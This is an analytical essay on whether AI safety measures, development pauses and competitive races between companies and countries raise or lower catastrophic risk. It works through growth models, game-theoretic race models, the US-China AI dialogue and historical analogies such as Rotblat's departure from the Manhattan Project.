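In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne object that safety measures may increase the danger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her falling, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her fall now, when she would only break an ankle.

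Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A serious failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. Safety measures mean that AI will be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to find the false premise. They exclude ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which does not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

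The first premise is the easiest to doubt, but the argument can hold even if that premise is uncertain. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people. A safeguard would either prevent failure altogether or delay it until it would kill 100,000. The safeguard reduces expected deaths only if it has more than a 90 per cent chance of working.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can improve fast enough to meet such a standard, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, and preventing all harm requires precision that causing harm does not. They add that if AI strengthens defence and attack equally, attack will sometimes be briefly ahead, and the later this happens, the more damage it will do. This last point is a problem for Carlsmith's hope that AI will help safety keep pace.

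The best reply is that chalk is dangerous only because the climber keeps going up. If her guide gave her chalk but stopped her at ten feet, the chalk would make her safer. Similarly, a safeguard cannot lead to a worse failure if developers add it to an existing system and do not treat it as permission to build a stronger one. The argument is therefore a serious problem for a company that uses each safety result to justify its next model, but it is not a good reason to give up safety research.

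Failures after the first one also matter. Cappelen and colleagues consider an example in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be the much larger one on the town. They reply that with AI the later disasters are not certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself.

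### Small disasters as warnings

Some people conclude from cases like the village that a small AI disaster would be useful because it would frighten people into preventing a large one. Learning from disasters that happen is sensible, but allowing one to happen for the sake of the lesson is much harder to justify.

If a disaster that killed 10,000 people lowered the chance of human extinction by even one in 100,000, it would save about 80,000 lives on average. But it could also raise that chance by the same amount, for example by persuading governments that they need more powerful AI for defence. Unless we know which effect is larger, this calculation is no reason to let the disaster happen.

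The disaster would also have to be serious enough to change what people do. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a minor fall may teach a climber little. Yet those who allowed the disaster would need to be able to keep it small. People would have to learn the right lesson and act on it before AI became much more powerful, and there would have to be no safer way to teach that lesson.

The last condition will rarely hold for a developer that knows about a fault. A water company that finds lead in its pipes and wants the council to pay for new ones can publish its test results instead of letting people fall ill to prove its point. A developer can likewise demonstrate a fault in a controlled experiment, describe a near miss or invite outsiders to examine the system. The attack on the Hugging Face website in July was enough to make Amodei call for a slower pace, even though it was far less serious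 than a mass killing.

Even if every condition held, the victims would have a strong complaint. They would have died so that others could learn, though no one had asked them and the people who let it happen could have protected them.

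## Whether delay would make the danger greater

A developer with nothing more to learn from dangerous systems could still argue that delay would increase the danger. During a delay, people remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered diseases without help from advanced AI. Unused computing power may also build up, so that AI advances more abruptly when work resumes.

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have suggested that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which people can already destroy civilisation but may become lastingly safe if they survive. If they are right, humanity has a reason to get through this period quickly.

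While at Columbia University, Leopold Aschenbrenner turned this idea into an economic model in which inventors can work on ordinary technology or on safety. Poor societies mostly want more goods, while richer ones value safety more, as in Jones's model, and spend more on it. The yearly risk of catastrophe therefore rises and then falls. This pattern is called a Kuznets curve, and pollution often follows it as countries industrialise and later clean up. Faster growth makes the dangerous years worse, but *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that the total risk may still fall because there are fewer of those years. However, Aschenbrenner also found that a catastrophe may be impossible to avert if the danger grows fast enough with the economy and research yields rapidly diminishing returns.

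Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a simpler idea. Suppose the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, and the world must pass through every level. Moving faster then means spending less time at each one. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the yearly risk at that level and v(A) the speed at which the world passes through it. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is

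e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA

If X, the total risk accumulated over time, is 0.4, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 67 per cent. Doubling the speed of development halves X and raises that chance to 82 per cent. If X is infinite because the danger never falls far enough, a catastrophe will happen eventually, even with a temporary burst of speed.

In this model, humanity cannot survive permanent stagnation. At a constant risk of 0.2 per cent a year, its chance of survival drops below one half after about 350 years and keeps falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. That year may have been safer than the present, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions they would presumably fail to survive them.

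Halting one technology also does not stop the rest of the world from changing. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power. People still wanted electricity, so they burned more coal.

### When speed stops helping

The result holds only if everything that affects the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve with time, regardless of how fast technology advances. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is time, and the safety measures multiply the danger by (1 + t)^(−2). If k is ½, the danger summed over all time, X, is 2 and humanity has a 14 per cent chance of survival. If faster progress raises k to 1½, X becomes infinite and the chance falls to zero.

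People who want to pause AI development usually want to stop capability work while safety research continues, which is close to the counterexample. The theorem would be an argument against a pause only if safety research had to stop too, or achieved nothing without more capable models.

In the fuller version of the model, society chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. The yearly risk is proportional to

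A^α × x^β

where x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, and β is larger than both α and 1. As an example, let α be 1 and β be 2. If technology doubles and people hold their consumption steady, x halves, and the risk falls by half (2 × ¼). A society that put all its growth into safety would therefore become steadily safer. Whether it chooses to spend enough depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption, and on a government that acts on their wishes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently extreme failures of policy can reverse the result.

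The case for speed is weaker still when the danger comes from progress itself. If each new experiment carries its own risk, running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. According to the latest version of the paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises this step risk if the danger increases more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. There is then a limit to how fast the world should grow, but the safest rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk, which accumulates over time.

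Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write in their abstract that the safest rate of technological progress "may easily be high". But that rate is for technology as a whole. A country could stop training larger AI models for five years while its vaccines, crops and power stations kept improving.

### Fifty years sooner

Suppose that nuclear war and other dangers carry a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of ending civilisation, and that safe superintelligence would remove them. If people wait 100 years, building it carries a 10 per cent step risk. Their chance of getting through both is

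0.998^100 × 0.90 = 73.7 per cent

Suppose a civilization faces a 0.2 per cent risk of destruction each year until it builds advanced AI, and building it after 100 years carries a further 10 per cent risk. Its chance of survival is 0.998^100 × 0.9, or about 74 per cent. If it builds the AI after 50 years instead, and the risk from building it is x, the chance is 0.998^50 × (1 − x). Building earlier improves the chance of survival only if x is below about 18.6 per cent, so saving 50 years justifies adding less than nine percentage points to the risk from building it.

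| Yearly state risk | Time saved | Highest step risk at which haste is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50 years | 18.6% |
| 0.2% | 5 years | 10.9% |
| 0.003% | 50 years | 10.1% |

Most proposed pauses would last for months or a few years, so the second row is closer to the decision developers face. At a state risk of 0.2 per cent, a five-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts the step risk by even one percentage point.

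State risk can also come from AI already in use. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive work. In his scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Limiting capability research to 7.7 per cent of the company's computing power extends the period to 30 months. This slowdown helps only if safety research makes good use of the extra time. If safety research achieves nothing, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with dangerous systems for longer.

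### Whether the danger ever falls

A *Book Review* of Aschenbrenner's argument, posted on a discussion forum, illustrates the argument with nuclear war. People accept a temporary rise in the yearly risk of war from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent because the risk will then fall to 0.05 per cent. If the rise lasts 20 years, the accumulated hazard is lower than it would have been without the rise only after a century, when both paths reach 20 per cent (100 × 0.2, or 20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.05). If the risk instead returns to 0.2 per cent, the accumulated hazard always remains higher.

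The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. He thinks people have mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote this complaint with some sympathy. According to a forum *Summary* of his work, he considers Aschenbrenner's model the best argument for a time of perils but objects that it ties the danger to consumption. The most worrying dangers plausibly come from technology, and people in a society that consumed less would still know how to make a pathogen.

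*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* argues in reply that knowledge does no harm until somebody uses it. A civilisation could know how to build nuclear weapons or advanced AI and still be safe if it never built them. This is reasonable for nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large factories, but much less reassuring for a technology that a small group could use in secret.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that Thorstad was criticising an earlier draft. In the later model, technology itself always raises the risk and policy lowers it, so the objection about consumption no longer applies. But the answer now depends on governments spending heavily on safety and being able to enforce their rules. Rich countries do spend more on clean air and safe workplaces, but they have also kept their nuclear weapons, partly because other countries have them.

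A supporter of AI might be right that superintelligence, not wealth, will end the time of perils, but cannot assume this when arguing about whether building superintelligence is worth the danger.

Thorstad's doubt also weakens some arguments for delay. If the risk stayed at 0.2 per cent a year forever, humanity's expected future would be about 500 years. Cutting the step risk from AI by one percentage point would then save about five expected years of human history, instead of the ten million in the earlier calculation about settling the stars. People alive now would still have good reason to want the reduction.

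Another objection, from a forum discussion titled *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, grants that the danger may eventually fall. But if the present risk is low and further development would first make it very high, it may still be better not to proceed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can answer that staying at the present level of risk forever is eventually fatal, but if that risk is low enough, there would be thousands of years to look for a safer way to develop.

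### Overhang

An overhang is unused computing power or methods that would let AI capability jump when a pause ends. Suppose a government stops companies from training larger models but lets factories keep making chips. The computing power used for training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If a company's supply grew at that rate during a two-year pause, the company could resume training with 16 times as much. It might skip several generations of models that people would otherwise have studied and adapted to.

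*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) adds that cheap hardware would let more groups build superintelligence. Small teams may be unable to afford safety researchers, and inspectors would find it harder to watch hundreds of laboratories than three or four. In the worst case, anyone could build superintelligence on a personal computer.

OpenAI used this argument in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company thought AGI might be safest if it came soon and developed slowly, partly because less unused computing power would have built up by then.

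Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much faster progress would be after a pause. In the model, computing power quadruples in a year, which doubles the speed of research. By his formula, a company that paused for 12 months at the start of the 18-month period would then make the same progress in about 11 months. The pause would delay the final system by only about five months, and progress after it would be about 60 per cent faster, which is a serious acceleration but not an overnight jump. The figures rest on forecasters' judgements, since nobody has observed the end of a long pause.

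In Gan's scenario, this pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research makes no progress, because the company waits with a fairly safe model and then spends less time with dangerous ones. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the company then waits with a dangerous model. Bostrom prefers a late pause because he expects it to bring a burst of safety progress. Gan's result suggests that without that burst, a late pause could do harm.

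Gan assumes that each advance is equally dangerous however quickly it happens. The strongest version of the worry about overhang is that this assumption is wrong. If two advances in one month are more than twice as dangerous as one alone, catching up quickly after a pause could cancel the benefit of the pause.

But a company would not have to catch up quickly after a pause. After a year's pause, Gan's company could follow its original schedule using one eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety research. A government that feared a jump could require this, or limit the supply of chips during the pause. If the company's computing power did not grow in that time, it would have no extra computing power when it resumed.

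The overhang argument also doesn't justify buying more chips. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres. Chips already in use are not an overhang, but building more makes any later pause harder and brings dangerous systems sooner. A developer worried about overhang should want the supply of chips to grow more slowly.

McAleese considers the possible defence that well-funded companies should buy enough hardware to reach superintelligence before less careful groups can afford it. He concedes that this would leave less time for alignment research and could easily increase the total risk. He thinks slower hardware progress might be better, because it would keep the number of developers small without shortening that time.

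### Protection from other dangers

Bostrom's hope that superintelligence would protect people from other disasters carries more weight if those disasters are likely. McAleese compares them with the danger from AI, using Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe this century:

| Source | Chance this century |
|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
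| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |

McAleese estimates that state risks, such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, total about 0.003 per cent a year. He guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point, roughly 300 times as much. If state risks were the only dangers besides AI, he says, humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

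The main risks to compare with AI's are those from engineered pandemics and the other new technologies, which together come to about 8 per cent, close to the 10 per cent for AI. McAleese concludes that if their total is higher than the risk from AI, or is rising, faster AI development might make humanity safer.

Binder's rule implies that people deciding whether to wait another year should compare how much that year adds to the other dangers with how much it reduces the danger from AI, because comparing the totals can mislead. If the 8 per cent risk from other dangers is spread evenly over a century, it comes to 0.08 per cent a year, about a twelfth of McAleese's estimate of the yearly gain from alignment research. The two would be roughly equal only if the whole 8 per cent fell within the next eight years or so.

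Someone could instead argue that the total risk depends on which danger comes first. If people face the other technologies first, with an 8 per cent risk, and then AI, with a 10 per cent risk, their total risk is about 17 per cent (1 − 0.92 × 0.90). If AI comes first and removes the other dangers, they face only the risk from AI. Putting AI first is therefore better as long as hurrying doesn't raise its risk to about 17 per cent or more. McAleese's own guess, which he calls very uncertain, was that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

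Governments could also change the order in which technologies arrive without hurrying AI. They could slow the most dangerous research in biology and pay for vaccines and better detection of new diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this may well reduce the danger from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. These measures could also start in time to counter bioweapons designed with weaker AI.

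### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. Most fall into five groups.

| Harm | How it could happen | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Longer exposure | People live longer with existing AI and other dangers that better AI might have reduced | Every pause that delays safe AI |
| Displacement | Work moves abroad, underground or into military projects, or countries cheat | Pauses with exemptions or weak inspection |
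| Overhang | Chips and methods improve while training stops | Pauses that ignore chips and set no limits on what follows |
| Political backlash | Early warnings look foolish, activists turn violent, or AI companies close ranks | Mistimed or divisive campaigns, even if no pause follows |
| Bad or lasting controls | Box-ticking replaces safety work, enforcers gain too much power, or the ban never ends | Pauses with vague rules, unchecked enforcement or no way out |

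Longer exposure is the only one of these harms that counts against every pause, and how much it matters depends on how long the pause lasts. The worked cases above are attempts to weigh it against the gain in safety. The other harms are reasons to design a pause carefully. Bostrom also fears that a pause could cause a recession and make people fight harder over what remains. That seems most likely if a government suddenly withdrew AI that businesses already relied on, and less likely if it stopped only the training of more capable models.

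A delay cannot be designed to avoid all these harms at once. A worldwide ban with strict inspections could keep developers from moving abroad. But Bostrom warns that such a ban is more likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere, and that its enforcers might eventually form a kind of global tyranny. Relaxing the inspections reduces that danger but makes cheating easier.

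A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom describes a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but keeps deciding to do it later. Officials might likewise postpone the launch of AGI each time the date arrived. An agreement that expired unless governments voted to renew it would make this less likely, though they could keep renewing it.

Bostrom does not rule out a pause. He says that even a failed campaign for one might bring more money for safety research, and he considers an agreement between the United States and China to briefly suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent. But it would last only until a competitor caught up, unless the competitor agreed to stop too.

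## Whether rivals make the risk unavoidable

A competitor could overtake a developer that paused alone, so many developers say that if they do not build advanced AI, someone worse will. Thompson imagines future observers reading the companies' warnings and concluding that the people who wrote them were "essentially poisoned by the conviction that they had no choice".

The rivalry argument has three premises:

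1. Arrival: the rival would build the system anyway.
2. Improvement: the outcome is better if this developer takes part.
3. No acceleration: taking part does not speed the rival up.

Suppose a careless company, working alone, would build superintelligence with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a careful company would do so with a 10 per cent risk. If the careful company joins in and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to 15 per cent. But competition may leave both companies less time for safety work. If that raises each company's risk by half, to 30 and 15 per cent, the overall risk is 22.5 per cent, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. Joining reduces the overall risk only if competition raises each company's risk by less than a third.

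"Someone worse" can also mean someone with worse aims, such as the authoritarian states that Amodei fears. Even a safe superintelligence could be terrible in a dictator's hands, and a developer might accept some extra risk of catastrophe to prevent that. But this reason does not apply to a race between two American companies, both of which the US government could slow down.

### When someone else would do it anyway

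The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined a similar excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his examples, a hundred bandits rob a hundred villagers, each of whom has a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, he leaves one villager hungry. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager could notice the effect of any single bandit, yet the villagers still lose everything. Glover concluded that harms too small to notice still count. A company that adds only slightly to the danger from AI is in much the same position as a bandit who takes one bean from every bowl.

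A replaceable person has a different excuse, because the harm would be just as great without him. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job. A utilitarian would tell George to accept, since he would do less damage than the other chemist. Williams thought this ignored George's special responsibility for his own actions.

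Even on the utilitarian view, George is excused only if he works more slowly than his replacement would. A company that takes part because its rivals are reckless, and then sets the pace for all of them, cannot use that excuse.

Someone who refuses may also have effects that a replacement cannot undo. In September Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned because he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Anthropic could presumably hire someone else to do his work, but according to Thompson, his resignation post had more than 100 million views within a day.

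In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit replied that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. Two AI companies that each say the other would create the risk anyway are in a similar position, because the danger would be much smaller if both stopped.

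A rival would also rarely build the same system at the same time. If a rival would have built the same dangerous system eight months later, the company that builds it now gives the world eight fewer months to prepare.

### A game with two players

Suppose two sides are competing to build superintelligence. The winner gets 100 points and the loser 20, so evenly matched sides can expect 60 each. A catastrophe gives both nothing. The chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if both hold back and higher if at least one side races. The table shows what each side can expect when racing carries a 20 per cent risk and when it carries a 60 per cent risk.

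| Choices | Racing carries a 20% risk | Racing carries a 60% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 57 each | 57 each |
| One races alone | 80 for the racer, 16 for the other | 40 for the racer, 8 for the other |
| Both race | 48 each | 24 each |

At a risk of 20 per cent, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the rival holds back, racing brings 80 instead of 57, and if the rival races, racing brings 48 instead of 16. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 48, although each would get 57 if both held back.

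At a risk of 60 per cent, a side that races alone gets 40, less than the 57 it would get by holding back too. Mutual restraint is now stable, since neither side gains by abandoning it alone. But mutual racing is also stable, because a side that holds back while its rival races gets only 8. The choice therefore depends on trust, and each side should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above about 48 per cent. If racing carried a 90 per cent risk, a chance of 8 per cent would be enough.

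With these payoffs, the dilemma becomes a problem of trust at a risk of 43 per cent, where a lone racer can expect exactly 57. The rivalry argument is therefore strongest when the danger is moderate. Someone who thinks a race would probably kill everyone has much less reason to join it.

In the 20 per cent case, a second side that joins raises its own expected score from 16 to 48 and lowers its rival's from 80 to 48, so the total remains 96. The rest of the world gains nothing unless the second side would be a safer or better winner. An enforceable agreement to hold back would raise the total to 114.

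### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

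Suppose that nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team also has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. The table applies this formula, and those for better-informed teams, to a case where μ is 2, meaning that the range of ability is twice the most that a team could gain by abandoning safety.

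| Teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster, and so does greater enmity between them. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities does too. A team that knows it is weak takes less care over safety to catch up, and a leader that knows it has a close rival does the same to stay ahead.

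When everyone knows every team's ability, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 per cent risk of disaster, while one that is a full point ahead takes no risk. A careful company therefore has a reason to want a large lead. But the companies behind it have the same reason to catch up, and an additional competitor is more likely to narrow the lead than to widen it.

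The teams in this model have no option of agreeing to stop. They also regard defeat by their bitterest enemy as at least as bad as a disaster, although a disaster might kill everyone and a defeat might not.

### When governments would rather hold back

The argument for beating China to superintelligence usually assumes that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this assumption and argue that it makes a race extremely dangerous. China might attack American data centres before the system was finished, since waiting would leave China defenceless. An advance quick enough to overwhelm a nuclear power would also leave little time to learn how to control the system. And the few people who controlled it could seize power in the United States as well as abroad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an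 AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a problem of trust, like the 60 per cent case above, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They do not assume that governments care about humanity. In one of their examples, the United States cares only about its own survival and thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which the United States considers just as bad as losing control. The United States will therefore build it. But if an agreement cut the chance of China building it to 5 per cent, the United States would hold back.

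Inspections would only have to give each side enough confidence that the other is complying. Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI by its enormous data centres. They admit that this would be harder if developers could train models across many sites or with much less computing power. Inspection is also difficult because a frontier developer's next general model is usually its next commercial product. Inspectors might therefore have to judge how capable a model is as well as how many chips its developer uses.

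The argument also depends on both governments seeing the danger. If Beijing thought AI would be easy to control, it would want to race even if Washington held back.

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a government must think losing control would be before it pauses. In their model, a country that races runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a country that pauses runs no such risk and might still win. They measure the harm of a catastrophe, C, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1 and, in the harshest case, a safe defeat is worth 0.

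Their formulas give these results for two evenly matched countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible:

| Cost of losing control | Result |
|---|---|
| C below 1.6 | Both race |
| C between 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause |
| C above 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

If a safe defeat is worth 0.3 because the loser still shares some of the benefits, the boundaries fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If the model's measure of the countries' uncertainty doubles instead, the original boundaries fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because neither country can be confident of winning by cutting corners.

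When one country is ahead, the two have different incentives. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both took the same precautions, and that a safe defeat is again worth nothing. The leader then pauses once C is above about 1.4, even if its rival is racing. The country behind keeps racing until C reaches 3.6, even if the leader has paused. Between these values, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it. An American official who says that China would not pause first may therefore be right, but by the same calculation the United States, as the leader, has less reason to race than China does.

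Roussel and colleagues probably make pausing look too attractive, because they assume that a country that pauses and then wins can build superintelligence with no risk at all. They also treat the race as a single decision, although governments can watch each other and respond.

### Seeing a rival stop

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use these remarks to introduce a model of two companies that face a step risk and each decide when to stop for good.

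If each company can immediately see the other stop, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival already had. A company that stops there knows that its rival will follow. If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop may fall far behind, and both may race until there is a disaster.

In their simplest example, racing forever is stable only if the news takes longer, on average, than

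(λ − α + β)/(rα)

where λ is the rate at which disaster strikes during development, α is the growth in a company's profits from its own progress, β is the loss from its rival's progress and r is the rate at which it discounts future profits. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with λ at 1, α at 0.5, β at 0.25 and r at 0.1. If these are yearly rates, the chance of disaster is 63 per cent a year and the limit is 15 years. Almost any monitoring would then be good enough. But if λ is below α, which here means a chance of disaster below about 39 per cent a year, each company keeps going even after its rival has stopped.

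Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can also do harm when the companies distrust each other. With the same numbers, suppose each company thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever stop. If the news takes three years to arrive, both may still stop on an agreed date. If it takes one year, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon follow.

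*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which companies can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the most capable system gets ahead of it. The companies race when the danger is low, keep pace with safety research when it is high, and may do either when it is in between. Suppose racing together would raise both companies' profits by 25 per cent a year, and safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development. Keeping pace with safety research would halve that profit growth, so it pays better than racing only if racing carries a hazard above 12.5 per cent a year.

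That threshold is very high for everyone else. The companies in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the companies would cooperate more readily if they cared about anyone else's losses. Self-interest might therefore stop a race that was nearly certain to end in disaster, but allow one with a risk that most people would find horrifying.

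Fudenberg and Koh also find that cooperation is harder when companies can hide their most capable models, because a cheat can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that information is dangerous, because the teams in their model choose once and cannot react, so information only helps them decide how much safety to sacrifice. Companies that can react can also use information to reward a rival for holding back.

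### Rivals in late 2026

According to AI Futures Project estimates cited by Gan, the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader halted, the rival would need about a year to catch up. The arrival premise therefore looks fairly plausible for a general-purpose system just beyond today's best. It is much less certain for superintelligence, which nobody has built and which may require ideas the rival lacks.

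If these estimates are right, the leader could also delay for several months, perhaps a year, without falling behind. It could spend that time on safety research, which would be especially valuable if AGI brought the burst of progress that Bostrom expects. A company has less time than its country, because its closest competitor may be in the same country. But a national government could give all its companies the full delay by slowing them down together.

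A rival that is at most eight months behind but needs a year to catch up probably benefits from the leader's work, though less computing power could also explain some of the difference. A leader shows its rivals which methods work, and they can hire its staff, steal its models or train their own models on its outputs. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it said performed about as well, and let anyone download it. OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's engineers also made their own advances, but a developer cannot assume that its progress doesn't speed up its rivals.

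The rival's plans may also change if the two governments reach an agreement. In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", so the name does not restrict the talks to systems that surpass people. China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

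On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. He added that a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

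None of these announcements limits what either country may build or allows inspections. Through a channel for reporting incidents, Washington would learn that a Chinese system had gone wrong, but not whether China was training a more dangerous one. Still, regular contact could help if trust is the main obstacle, and shared testing methods could persuade both governments that the danger is real. More than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow frontier development. Critics reply that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

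### The German bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, in early 1944. He had misgivings about the weapon, but he feared Germany would build one and thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

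Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their attempt to build a bomb. He no longer had a reason to work on one, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

Rotblat wrote that some of the scientists who stayed wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. The hope of ending the war sooner was a serious argument for staying, but it differed from the one that had brought many of them to the project. It needed its own defence, including an answer to whether Japan would have surrendered without the bomb.

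The project also helped a rival. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy.

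## Limits that would keep the dangerous phase temporary

Rotblat had a clear rule for leaving the bomb project, but the project itself had no rule for stopping.

Rotblat's rule was an exit condition, a stated fact or date that would halt the dangerous phase. An argument from later benefits needs one because it can otherwise justify every new model in turn. Suppose Bostrom's heart patient survives her bypass, and the surgeon tells her that a second operation would make her better still. He may be right about that one, and about a third and a fourth. Each time, the calculation leaves out the risks she has already survived and counts the benefits of the next operation. A developer could likewise say after every model that the great cures will come from the next one.

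Some exit conditions mark success, such as proof that the systems are safe. Others halt the work because a test has failed, a date has passed or a rival has stopped. People outside the company must be able to tell whether either kind has been met. Amodei's promise that Anthropic will stop if it comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely is a poor exit condition because outsiders can't see what the company believes.

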